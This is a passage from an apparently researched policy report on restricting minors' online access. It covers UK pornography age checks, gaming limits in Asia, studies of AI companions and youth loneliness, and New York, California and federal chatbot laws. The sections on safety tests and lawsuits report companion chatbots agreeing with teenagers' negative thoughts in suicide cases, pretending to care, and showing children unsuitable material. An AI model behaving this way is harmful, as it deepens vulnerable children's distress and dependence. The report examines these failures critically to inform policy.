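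Among big sites, the share of use on complying services is therefore probably higher in Britain than it was in the United States. But the top ten attract only about a fifth of British visitors to adult sites, and Ofcom estimates that people in Britain visit around 20,000 pornography services. Smaller sites are much less likely to check ages. Since January 2026, the number of top-100 sites with checks has been falling, because sites without them have become popular enough to enter the list.

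Ofcom found that British visits to pornography sites fell by a third after the checks began, according to MLex's *UK visits to porn sites fall by a third* (2025). TechRadar's *The age verification effect* reports that Pornhub told the BBC its British visits had fallen by 77%. Some of the missing visitors went to sites without checks. Ofcom followed 17 such sites and found that ten gained visitors, with one growing from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000. Other visitors may have started using a VPN, which would have removed them from the British count.

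The number of people using VPN apps each day rose from 1.2 million before the checks to 2.2 million, and Ofcom says that use has stayed high. This replaces Ofcom's earlier account, based on data from another company, Apptopia, of a brief rise to around 1.5 million. BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey for the British government, repeats the earlier account and says that the number fell back to 900,000 by November. Both series are estimates based on mobile apps, and their disagreement shows that usage data can also mislead when the sample behind them is uncertain.

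Neither series includes users' ages or reasons. *New data shows no rise in children's VPN use* (Freeman-Tayler, 2025) found no evidence that children had used VPNs to get around the checks. In an Ofcom survey from March 2026, 5% of 11- to 17-year-olds said they had used a VPN in the past six months to reach content or features meant for older people. These answers are self-reported, but they suggest that many of the extra million users were adults.

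Reported evasion is much higher when all methods are counted. In May 2026, 39% of 11- to 17-year-olds told BMG Research that they had got around an age check at least once. Most of this involved simple checks, such as ticking a box or entering a date of birth, and only 10% said they had evaded a check by changing their apparent location. In eSafety's survey of Australian children, too, far more had kept their accounts by giving a false age than by using a VPN.

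#### Recorded use by British children

Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026) comes closest to providing what the American data lack. Between October 2025 and March 2026, Ofcom tracked the phones, tablets and computers of 701 children aged 8 to 14 for 28 days each. Of these children, 54 (8%) spent at least a second on a pornography site. Half of the 54 visited only sites with age checks. The other half, 4% of the sample, reached at least one site without checks and so probably saw pornography.

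Almost two-thirds of visits lasted less than ten seconds, and the typical child who visited one pornography site went on to others. Ofcom thinks many of these children were looking for a site that would let them in. Most children who visited pornography sites had come from a search engine at least once, so it is unlikely that many of them arrived only by accident.

One child spent more time on such sites than all the others combined, using seven animated pornography sites that had no age checks. Ofcom left this child out of its averages. Here, as with American adults, the average is a poor guide to the heaviest users' behavior.

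These data can't show how far the checks reduced children's use. Ofcom also tracked children before the checks, but it has since changed how it recruits and screens them and does not treat the two rounds as comparable. Only five children visited pornography sites in both rounds. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8, but four of the five visited more sites than before. One 14-year-old boy used only Pornhub in the first round, for 26 minutes. In the second he spent an hour on 25 sites, nearly half of it on a single site without checks.

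Ofcom's tracker also turns off when someone uses a VPN on an iPhone or iPad, so it misses the behaviour of most interest. The study did not cover games consoles or teenagers over 14, who are the most likely to use VPNs.

For older teenagers, use can be compared before and after age checks, but only on dating apps. In both May and December 2025, 12% of 15- to 17-year-olds who go online used at least one of Britain's three biggest dating apps, according to Ipsos data. The dating services Ofcom examined had face scans by December, but several lacked the safeguards it recommends. The samples were only 193 and 118 teenagers, so use could have halved without the data showing it. Still, users spent between one and four hours on each app in December, far longer than a failed age check takes.

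By July 2026, Ofcom had fined seven providers of adult sites, and about three-quarters of the services it had investigated had added checks or blocked British users. In September, Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether Aylo had met its duty to keep children from pornography. Until the investigation ends, it is unclear how well even the most prominent complying site has met that duty.

### Gaming limits in South Korea and China

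Limits on online games are an older test of restrictions on minors. In 2011, South Korea barred under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 a.m., a curfew it dropped a decade later. Children could still play during the other 18 hours, so they could obey the rule without playing any less.

From November 2019, China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on ordinary days and three hours on holidays, and banned them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In 2021 the government cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, weekends and holidays only, according to TechSpot.

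In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) examined 7 billion hours of play to see whether the 2019 limits had worked. The records came from Unity, whose software runs many games, and covered about 2.4 billion player profiles from August 2019 to January 2020, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Researchers find China's game time limits ineffective in reducing excessive play*. The team defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days a week, according to Dao Insights.

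Heavy play did not fall after the limits began. An account was 1.14 times as likely as before to show heavy play in any given week. The team had decided in advance that any increase short of a doubling was too small to matter, so it did not interpret this as a real increase. Accounting for the 2021 rules did not change the conclusion.

The estimate is extremely precise because it draws on so many accounts, but it is a poor guide to what children did. There were more profiles than people in China, and most must have belonged to adults, whom the limits did not cover. If minors held one in ten of the heavy accounts and every one of them had obeyed, heavy play would have fallen by only 10%, far less than the change the study was designed to detect. This is dilution again, and a larger sample would not fix it. The study also could not detect a child cutting down from two hours a day to one and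 a half, because neither amount counts as heavy.

Wang, in *Restricting Video Games in China*, studied minors directly and found a more favourable result. Using difference-in-differences, Wang estimated that the 2021 rule reduced their internet use by 56 minutes a day. This large effect does not contradict the findings of Zendle and colleagues, who studied accounts of all ages and only extreme play. But Wang also measured outcomes such as sleep and reading, which only questionnaires can capture. If the internet figure came from questionnaires too, children may have under-reported their use once the law restricted it.

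It is less clear what children did with the time. The working paper reports no measurable effect on study effort, grades or health, but it does find that test scores fell slightly once teenagers aged out of the restriction. According to a summary of the later journal version, *Screen time, test scores, and state control*, children studied more and their test scores improved. Because the findings changed between versions, any academic benefit is less certain than the drop in time online.

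## What surveys, trials and safety tests show about minors and AI companions

There is less research on AI companions than on phones, social media or gaming, and it is newer. Surveys of young people link emotional use of chatbots to loneliness and distress, but they cannot show which comes first. Most of the studies that could separate cause from effect had adult participants. Regulators and campaign groups have found serious gaps in companion services' safeguards, and families have sued over harm to teenagers.

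### Surveys link emotional use to loneliness

The polling firm Gallup and the Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026, according to *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026). Gault (2026) writes in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that a third of them had used AI as a companion, and that those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness.

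The sample is large, but only three of the eight ages it covers are below 18. In 14 of the countries, Gallup relied on online samples that did not give every young person a known chance of taking part. Respondents in different countries may also have understood AI friendship differently. Almost half of the Australians with an AI friend rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

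Surveys that include younger children found similar links. The University of Ottawa reports on 39,761 pupils in grades 4 to 12 at Ontario schools. In the United States, the JED Foundation asked students about AI and mental health, and Common Sense Media asked 1,204 children how often they used AI and how often they felt lonely.

| Survey | Who answered | Use it measured | What went with that use |
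|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, reported by Gault | 15- to 22-year-olds in 16 countries | AI as a friend | More loneliness |
| uOttawa | Ontario pupils in grades 4 to 12 | Chatbot for feelings or relationship advice (21%) | More emotional problems and isolation, and more doubt about mattering to others |
| JED Foundation, reported by NPR | US students aged 9 to 17 | AI when in emotional distress | Poorer mental health, and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts |
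| Common Sense Media | US children aged 9 to 17 | Any AI, daily | 54% lonely at least sometimes, against 33% of those who used AI less than monthly or never |

Of these links, only the one Gallup found concerns using AI as a friend. Common Sense Media asked how often people used any kind of AI, including the summaries at the top of search results, so the gap between 54% and 33% is weak evidence about companions. A narrower result from the same survey is more useful. Among AI users, 45% of those who felt lonely at least sometimes had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 31% of those who hardly ever or never felt lonely.

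### Why the link does not settle the cause

Chatbots may make teenagers lonelier, or lonely teenagers may turn to chatbots. Gallup's researchers say they cannot distinguish between these explanations from their findings, and the JED Foundation and Common Sense Media give the same warning about their own findings.

An invented example shows how far a survey can mislead. Suppose 300 of 1,000 teenagers are lonely, 20% of the lonely ones and 10% of the others use an AI companion, and companions have no effect on anyone.

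| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 companion users | 60 | 70 | 46% |
| 870 non-users | 240 | 630 | 28% |

A survey would show that companion users are much more likely to be lonely than non-users, even though the companions had no effect on loneliness. If companions instead helped 10 of the 60 lonely users stop feeling lonely, the survey would still show that 50 of the 130 users (38%) were lonely, compared with 28% of non-users. A link between companion use and loneliness is therefore compatible with harm, no effect or a modest benefit.

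Some surveys make this problem worse by counting requests for help as use. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a representative survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, nearly a fifth of whom had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Those who asked would probably have worse mental health on average than those who didn't, even if the advice was good.

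Other circumstances can affect both chatbot use and loneliness. In Gallup's survey, household finances, safety at home and the relationship with a caregiver were more strongly linked to wellbeing than online habits. Young people who were well off on all three rated their lives 3.4 points higher on a 10-point scale than those who were badly off on all three. If teenagers with unhappy homes are also more likely to confide in a chatbot, a survey that doesn't account for home life will overstate how much the chatbot contributes to their unhappiness.

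Income may work in the opposite direction. The 74's *Young people turn to AI to be ‘their real, unfiltered selves’* reports on a survey of 2,383 Americans aged 13 to 24 by the Rithm Project, a nonprofit that studies human connection. Low-income respondents were about a third as likely as others to use AI, but 21% of them felt lonely often or all the time, compared with 6% of high-income respondents. Because many lonely young people hardly use AI, a simple comparison of users with non-users could understate any harm.

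The Rithm Project also found that loneliness and number of friends barely predicted dependence on AI, while feeling like a burden to others or having no one to turn to predicted it much better. This is compatible with Gallup's findings, which concern who uses AI as a friend at all, not who becomes dependent on it. The Rithm Project describes two groups who report having plenty of friends and use AI to work through their emotions. One group uses it alongside talking to people, while the other uses it instead, because they feel they cannot bring their problems to anyone. A ban would take most from the second group, and it might either push them back towards their friends or leave them with nobody.

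### Studies that follow the same people

Researchers can get closer to cause and effect by surveying the same people several times over a period of months. They can then check whether heavy chatbot users later become lonelier, or whether lonely people later use chatbots more.

The largest such study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months and found both patterns, depending on how it measured loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, people whose chatbot use increased tended to become lonelier afterwards. On a broader measure of social connection, which the researchers consider more stable, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected later. The broader measure is probably the better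 guide, because a bad day can change someone's answer to a single question. The first result is still a reason for concern, and the study included no minors.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a research review, calls the evidence from studies that follow adolescents over time "especially limited". It describes one study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health later. The study covered dependence on AI in general, which can include being unable to start an essay without ChatGPT.

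Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data suggest children with worse mental health seek out AI and that using it may make their problems worse. Such a loop would fit the first result from the adult study, but not the one from China. If it exists, surveys would find the strongest link among children who were already struggling, and losing the chatbot could matter most to those same children.

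The purpose of AI use matters as well as its frequency. The review cites a study of young adults in which those who used AI for emotional support had more depression and anxiety, while those who used it for learning had less depression, anxiety and loneliness. This study also measured people at a single point in time, and it may only show that unhappy people and curious people use AI for different things. But it suggests that total hours of AI use are a poor measure of exposure to AI companions.

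### A three-week trial of a companion app

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned people either to chat every day with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games, so that the comparison wouldn't depend on who chooses to use a companion. Participants answered surveys during the trial and a final one on day 21.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a trial with 183 participants in which using an AI companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial ended, its word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

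The result is evidence against a large effect in either direction over three weeks, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. If the two groups were equal in size, each had about 90 people, enough to detect an effect of roughly 0.4 SD, or somewhat less if the analysis adjusts for participants' earlier answers. The study would probably have missed the 0.2 SD benefit or harm assumed in earlier examples.

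The trial also tested a mild form of companionship. For security reasons, the researchers asked participants not to tell Replika anything sensitive or identifying. Teenagers who rely on a companion confide in it, and this use worries parents and legislators most. Participants also chatted because the study required it, so they are a poor guide to how a companion affects someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year.

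People who want social connection may be affected more. Participants who wanted it tended to see Replika as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported a larger effect on their dealings with people. The researchers did not assign anyone to want connection or to see Replika as human, so this part of the trial, like a survey, cannot show cause and effect.

### An experiment with 11- to 15-year-olds

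For the experiment in *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) recruited 284 American pairs of one parent and one child aged 11 to 15. Everyone read two short conversations in random order, and no child talked to a chatbot for the study. In both conversations, a student complains to a chatbot that classmates ignored his or her ideas in a group project. In one, the chatbot has a "relational" style, speaking in the first person, saying it cares and promising to be there. In the other, it has a "transparent" style, which is still kind but more factual, and it mentions that AI has no feelings.

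Among the children, 66.8% preferred the relational chatbot and 13.8% the transparent one, while the rest wanted neither or were unsure. Parents choosing for their child also preferred the relational chatbot, but by a smaller margin (53.4% to 28.8%). The children rated the relational chatbot as more human and more trustworthy. The biggest difference was in emotional closeness, where it scored 3.62 out of 5 and the transparent one scored 2.83.

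Children probably found the warmer, relational chatbot more helpful than the transparent one, although Kim and colleagues conclude that they found both similarly helpful. The relational chatbot averaged 4.29 for helpfulness and the transparent one 3.88, a wider gap than the one for trust, which the team treats as real. The team's test of the helpfulness gap, which adjusted for the children's characteristics, narrowly missed significance. But a plain comparison of each child's two ratings would put the gap at more than three standard errors, which chance would very rarely produce. A rule that requires a cooler style may therefore make some children less willing to use a chatbot for advice.

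Children who preferred the relational style were more anxious on average, scoring 51.3 against 44.9 for those who preferred the transparent style, a gap of about 0.6 SD. Their parents also rated their family relationships as worse. Depression scores did not differ significantly. Only about 35 children preferred the transparent style, so these comparisons are rough.

The experiment supports the idea that a chatbot's style affects how close children feel to it, but the children were not comparing style alone. The student's own lines also differed, describing the day as "awful" in the relational conversation and saying it "wasn't good" in the transparent one. The sample was unusual too, since 58% of the children had used a companion app, about seven times the share eSafety found in Australia. Liking a conversation on paper is also very different from depending on a companion, and the experiment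 did not measure whether feeling close to a chatbot does children good or harm.

### Evidence of benefits

Some of the evidence favours companions, but it has the same weaknesses as the evidence against them. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion users had better wellbeing than non-users, especially if they were lonely. Most surveys of young people suggest the opposite. The difference may reflect age, culture or what the studies counted as use. The Japanese finding is also a correlation, and people who enjoy life may be quicker to try new apps.

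Khazanah Research Institute's *AI Companionship I* describes a study in which 30 of 1,006 students (3%) reported that Replika had curbed their suicidal thoughts and helped them avoid suicide. If even a few of them were right, the benefit to those few was very large. But the students were judging for themselves what would have happened without the app. Studies of this kind also tend to miss people who felt worse because of an app, since they are more likely to have stopped using it.

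The evidence that chatbots reduce symptoms in the short term by delivering a structured treatment, such as exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, is stronger than the evidence for companions, according to the review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*. The review describes the evidence that companions reduce loneliness as emerging at best. It also reports that some groups of users become dependent or withdraw from other people, but that nobody has established how much harm companions cause across a whole population.

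The therapy results do not apply to companions, which, unlike therapy programs, have no course of exercises and no end. The results do suggest that a rule covering every chatbot that discusses feelings could take away useful chatbots along with risky ones.

Children seem less attached to chatbots than the debate implies. In a survey by the Youth AI Safety Institute, 11% of teenagers and 15% of 9- to 12-year-olds who used AI said they enjoyed it "a lot", and AI had the widest gap between use and enjoyment of any screen media in the survey. When asked for the one platform they could not live without, 4% chose ChatGPT, while 66% of the younger group chose YouTube. But here too, averages hide the minority of children who are of concern. Among children who use AI every day, 42% told Common Sense Media that going without it for a month would be hard, compared with 20% of all children who use it,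 though much of that difficulty could be about homework.

### Safety tests and eSafety's findings

Safety tests show what a service will do, but not its average effect on users. Common Sense Media assessed Character.AI, Nomi and Replika and found "unacceptable risks" for under-18s. It also criticised services that claim to be for adults but rely on users to state their own age.

Testers who pose as teenagers can show that a companion will produce harmful material in response to certain prompts, but not how often real children write such prompts. Children's own reports fill part of this gap. Of the 823 chatbot users in the spring 2026 survey, 17% told Common Sense Media that a chatbot had shown or said something that was not OK or not meant for someone their age, and 8% said it had happened more than once. Only a third of those affected told a trusted adult. The question covered all chatbots,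 not only companions, and anything the child found unsuitable, from a crude joke to explicit sexual content.

eSafety took another approach in October 2025, when it used its legal powers to make four companion services answer questions about their safeguards. It published the findings in March 2026. A dash in the table means that eSafety's summary does not name the service under that failing.

| Failing | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
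|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robust age check | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did not direct users to crisis support when they mentioned self-harm | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did not check all AI models for unlawful or harmful material | – | Yes (what the models produced) | Yes (what users entered and what the models produced) | Yes (what users entered and what the models produced) |
| No dedicated safety staff or moderators | – | – | Yes | Yes |
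| Did not test all models for vulnerabilities | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Did not report child sexual abuse material to the authorities | – | Yes | – | Yes |

These findings are in one respect stronger evidence than a tester's judgment, because the companies supplied the answers and had no reason to invent failings. The answers are less reliable where a company claimed to have a safeguard. A service can refer users to a helpline too late or in response to the wrong messages, and a questionnaire would not reveal that.

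The missing crisis referrals matter most because, according to the surveys, children in distress are among the most likely to confide in a chatbot. These findings don't establish how many children the four services harmed, but they show that any harm would often have gone unnoticed, because a company with no safety staff has nobody to look for it. The report also covered only services sold as companions, while most Australian children who seek personal advice from AI use general-purpose chatbots.

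### Lawsuits and deaths

Families have taken AI companies to court over harm to teenagers. In 2025 BusinessGhana reported that Character.AI faced a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide in Florida and another in Texas that accused it of promoting violence. According to Scientific American, several companies, including OpenAI, have faced legal action over teenagers' use of their chatbots, so the claims are not limited to companion services.

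A lawsuit contains one side's allegations. Both sides may agree that a teenager had long conversations with a chatbot and later died, but a court has to decide whether the chatbot caused the death. A settlement would leave that question open, because a company can pay without accepting blame.

The conversations are evidence of how the chatbots behaved. Kim and colleagues describe the chatbots' language in widely reported suicide cases as human-like, intimate and highly affirming, sometimes to the point of agreeing with the user's negative thoughts. Agreeing with such thoughts would be a serious design failure even if the teenager would have died anyway. The children in their experiment also preferred this conversational style, and it appealed most to the anxious ones.

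Individual cases cannot show how common such harm is. Most American teenagers now use chatbots, so some of those who die by suicide would have used one recently even if chatbots had no effect. To find out whether chatbots raise the risk, researchers would need to compare chatbot use among teenagers who died by suicide or attempted it with use among similar teenagers who did not. Without a similar comparison, the reports of the 30 students who credited Replika with keeping them safe cannot show whether it lowers the risk.

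### Character.AI's removal of open-ended chat

The closest thing to a direct test of an access restriction came in November 2025, when Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. The service had accepted users from the age of 13, and minors could still use other parts of it. eSafety reports that the company also introduced age assurance for Australian users in early 2026.

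eSafety describes the change as a positive development that followed its questions to the company. Character.AI was also facing the American lawsuits, so the timing does not show which pressure mattered, or whether a company without such pressure would have done the same.

The restriction covered one service and one function, so, as in the American pornography data, its effect on children depends on how much of minors' companion use took place on Character.AI, how many of its young users passed as adults, and how many moved elsewhere. eSafety gives no figures for these. It surveyed Australian children after the change, but without an earlier survey that asked the same questions, the results cannot show whether companion use had fallen.

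Character.AI's records could answer part of the question. If many teenagers had lied about their age, the number of accounts listed as belonging to 18-year-olds would have jumped, through either new accounts or changed birth dates on old ones. Researchers could also compare 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds before and after the change, as the BMJ study did with Australia's age limit of 16, but with far more users. The records would not show whether the teenagers who left felt better or worse. Finding that out would have required surveying them before November 2025 and again afterwards.

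Suddenly losing access to a character might also cause harm. The users most attached to a character probably have the fewest people to replace it, and they would be hard to find in a study that began after the change. Phone bans are only loosely comparable, since pupils who put their phones in pouches get them back at the end of the day.

Teenagers who left Character.AI could use other AI companion services, although some of these were also restricting access. By March 2026, Chub AI had blocked Australian users, Chai had made them pay to chat, and Nomi had only committed to further age checks.

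## Access bans and design rules in companion chatbot laws

Character.AI decided what minors would lose when it ended open-ended chat for them. Legislators are now making that decision for the whole industry, and they disagree. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the think tank ITIF, counted nearly 100 chatbot safety bills in American states by August. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* reports that twelve states had passed such laws by July.

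Some of these laws would keep minors off AI companions altogether, while others only change how chatbots behave with minors. News reports often call both kinds bans.

### New York's age check

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), regulates any "covered AI companion". The definition is much wider than the name suggests and includes any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, so it covers ChatGPT as well as Character.AI. The Senate's first version of the bill used the term "advanced chatbot" with almost the same definition.

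The three exemptions are for customer service bots; tools for efficiency, research or technical assistance; and systems that businesses use internally. The first two are exempt only if they cannot respond on other topics. Schools have no exemption of their own, so a maths tutor that can also chat about a student's weekend is probably covered.

A company may offer a barred feature only if it does not know that the user is under 18 and has used an accepted method of age assurance to establish that the user is an adult. The first condition alone would give companies a reason not to ask users' ages. Under the second, a 40-year-old who has not proved her age gets the same restricted chatbot as a 15-year-old. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* that the governor's office interprets the law the same way.

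The state's attorney general can write rules on how to check ages. Until those rules exist, companies must offer more than one method, including one that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company. They can accept a user's claim to be a minor, but not a claim to be an adult. They must delete the age data immediately after the check.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The law does not define what counts as one violation, which could be one message, one user or one feature. Courts can also order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

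### The twelve barred features

California had signed its own law, known as Adam's Law, seven weeks earlier. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), overlaps with much of New York's. The table compares each of New York's twelve features with the closest California rule.

| New York: with minors, a chatbot may not | California's closest rule for minors |
|---|---|
| Suggest that it is a person or character who is human, alive or has human emotions | May not claim to be sentient, conscious, human or capable of emotion |
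| Imply a personal or professional relationship, or a role of authority | May not simulate romantic interest or claim special understanding based on a unique relationship |
| Present personal opinions or make emotional appeals | May not ask for gifts or purchases as necessary to keep the relationship |
| Engage in flattery or sycophancy | May not use excessive praise or flattery out of proportion to the context |
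| Raise the user's emotions unprompted | May not encourage reliance on it for emotional support |
| Use personal or health information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago | Memory across conversations is off unless a parent turns it on |
| Deceive minors about being a machine without feelings | Must give periodic notices that it is AI |
| Simulate companionship in any other way that the attorney general bars by regulation | No equivalent |
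| Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | May not encourage self-harm, suicidal thoughts, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol use |
| Encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help | May not discourage the child from telling a suitable adult about health or safety concerns, or encourage hiding use |
| Put engagement ahead of its safety guardrails | May not discourage breaks or suggest that the child needs to return often |
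| Produce sexually explicit material | May not engage in obscene or sexual abuse material |

The twelve items differ greatly in seriousness, but New York applies the same condition to all of them. Once a user has proved to be an adult, this law no longer stops a chatbot from flattering that user or promoting self-harm. Other laws still apply to adults, including New York's earlier companion law, in force since November 2025. According to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State* (2025), the earlier law requires companions to interrupt long sessions with notices and refer suicidal users to crisis services.

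New York's memory rule could work against its purpose. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that she has thought about suicide, and on Tuesday asks it how many painkillers are safe. What she said on Monday would be a good reason to answer differently, but the New York rule bars the chatbot from using mental health information from a previous session and makes no exception for safety. California's definition of memory, by contrast, excludes information needed to keep the child safe.

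### Why news reports called it a ban

New York's law bans chatbot features and does not forbid any child to use any chatbot. Yanes (2026) describes it this way in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, and Pluribus News' *New York lawmakers expand chatbot protections for kids* calls the bill "design-based". Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) was formally wrong when it reported in June that the bill prohibited companies from offering companion chatbots to under-18s.

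In practice, however, a service such as Replika could lawfully keep its teenage users only by dropping the features that make it a companion. *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo opposing the bill from the Business Council, a New York employers' group, summarises the state's 2025 legal definition of an AI companion as a system that simulates a lasting human relationship by remembering past interactions, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a personal dialogue. The new law bars unprompted emotional questions, personal memory and any suggestion of a relationship.

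The law has a milder effect on general-purpose chatbots. A teenager in New York can still ask ChatGPT for help with an essay or a breakup, but it may not claim to care or bring up the breakup a week later. The law is therefore written as a design mandate but also restricts minors' access to one function, companionship. Hochul described it as an access restriction at the signing, saying that minors would no longer have access to chatbots that pretend to be their friends, boyfriends or girlfriends.

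The Business Council went further and argued that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from essential technology. It was criticising an earlier version, which also barred chatbots from using words such as "I" and "me" and let individuals sue for punitive damages. Legislators dropped both provisions. The bill still has a broad definition and no education exemption, so the objection has some merit for tutoring tools, though not for chatbots as a whole.

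The same argument arose over California's new social media law, which requires platforms either to bar under-16s or to stop offering them "addictive" features such as infinite scroll. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said the definition was so broad that it amounted to a full ban. A design rule can become an access ban in practice if companies find it cheaper to exclude minors than to redesign the product.

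### California's defaults and time limits

California passed its first companion chatbot law, SB 243, in 2025. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the law required services to have a protocol for users who mention suicide. Services also had to tell minors that they were talking to AI, remind them to take breaks and prevent sexually explicit output. Senator Steve Padilla's office says the law gave families a right to sue.

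The California Legislature also passed a stricter bill that year, *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), which would have kept children from any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he thought it could amount to a ban for minors. His worry was reasonable because almost any language model can be made to produce something harmful, so "capable of" is a far harder standard to meet than "designed to".

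Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, is a compromise that OpenAI supported. It is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 after talking to ChatGPT. The law deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors and replaces them with a much longer set. But the deletion appears to come first. It has no start date of its own, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for new California laws, while most of the new duties begin on 1 July. Unless another law fills the gap, young Californians will have fewer specific protections from companions in the first half of 2027 than they have now.

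A company can comply either by establishing users' ages, mainly from information that a phone's operating system or app store supplies, or by giving everyone the protections meant for children. The second option requires no age checks. New York in effect also lets companies skip age checks, because they can remove the barred features for everyone.

Four default settings apply to minors, and only a parent can change them:

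- The chatbot does not remember earlier conversations, although users aged 16 and over may be able to continue saved ones.
- It sends no push notifications.
- A single session lasts at most one hour.
- Total use is at most two hours a day.

If no parent has linked an account, the settings stay as they are. Parents can also block children under 16 completely, so the law lets each family decide whether to ban access.

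The law's two-hour daily limit applies to each company separately, so a child who uses three companies' chatbots could spend six hours a day with them. The law also sets no minimum break between one-hour sessions.

Its crisis rules are also looser than reported. If a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, a company can either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis helpline, whereas Lecher writes that companies must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat. A company must try to notify a parent if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed.

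California and New York also differ in how much room they leave for error. California requires "reasonable measures" to prevent the barred behaviours, while New York makes it unlawful to provide them. Language models produce slightly different replies each time, so no company can guarantee that its chatbot will never break a rule. If a chatbot sent New York minors a million replies a day and one in 10,000 broke a rule, there would be 100 bad replies. If each counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be 100 × $25,000 = $2.5 million a day. The company could argue that a rare error is not a "design feature", the law's term for what it bars, but relying on that argument would be a large risk.

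California can fine companies up to $5,000 per affected child for negligence and $15,000 for intentional violations, and children who suffer actual harm can sue. Large companies must also pay for independent safety audits by 2029, but companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. That probably exempts most specialist companion services, so the first audits will mostly examine general-purpose chatbots, although three of the four companion services that eSafety questioned had no crisis referral.

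### The federal GUARD Act

The GUARD Act, a bill by Senator Josh Hawley, is the closest proposal to a national ban in the United States. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), and it reached the full Senate's calendar in May.

The U.S. Senate bill *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) would bar under-18s from AI companions. Companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until its owner proved they were an adult, and recheck users' ages periodically. Asking for a date of birth would not be enough. All chatbots, companions or not, would have to disclose at the start of each conversation that they are AI, and could not pose as doctors, therapists or other licensed professionals. Companies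 that knowingly or recklessly offered a chatbot that engaged minors in sexual conduct or pushed them towards suicide would face fines of up to $250,000 per offence.

The committee narrowed the bill's age-check requirement from nearly all chatbots in the 2025 version to only AI companions in the 2026 version, so the definition of a companion now determines which chatbots need them. A chatbot is a companion if it simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and meets one of two further tests. The first is that it shows lasting affection or attachment, or has conversations in which the user discloses emotions. The second is that it has a persistent persona and presents itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity.

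Character.AI's personas easily meet the second test. A lonely 14-year-old who confides in ChatGPT every night is a harder case. She discloses emotions, but whether ChatGPT simulates a relationship with her depends on how it answers. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties and privacy groups consider the bill's language too broad.

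OpenAI could avoid the ban by making ChatGPT less affectionate, at least with minors. The GUARD Act would therefore work much like New York's law, as a design mandate for general-purpose chatbots and, in effect, a ban on dedicated companions for minors. The clearest remaining difference is that the GUARD Act would require adults to have a verified account to use a companion at all.

Other senators prefer design mandates. A bill covered in News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) would require parental safeguards and prohibit romantic interactions with children. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes another such bill, the SAFE KIDS Act. In August a Senate committee advanced four child-safety proposals, some on chatbots, that conflict with a package the House had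 already passed, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

### Australia's content codes

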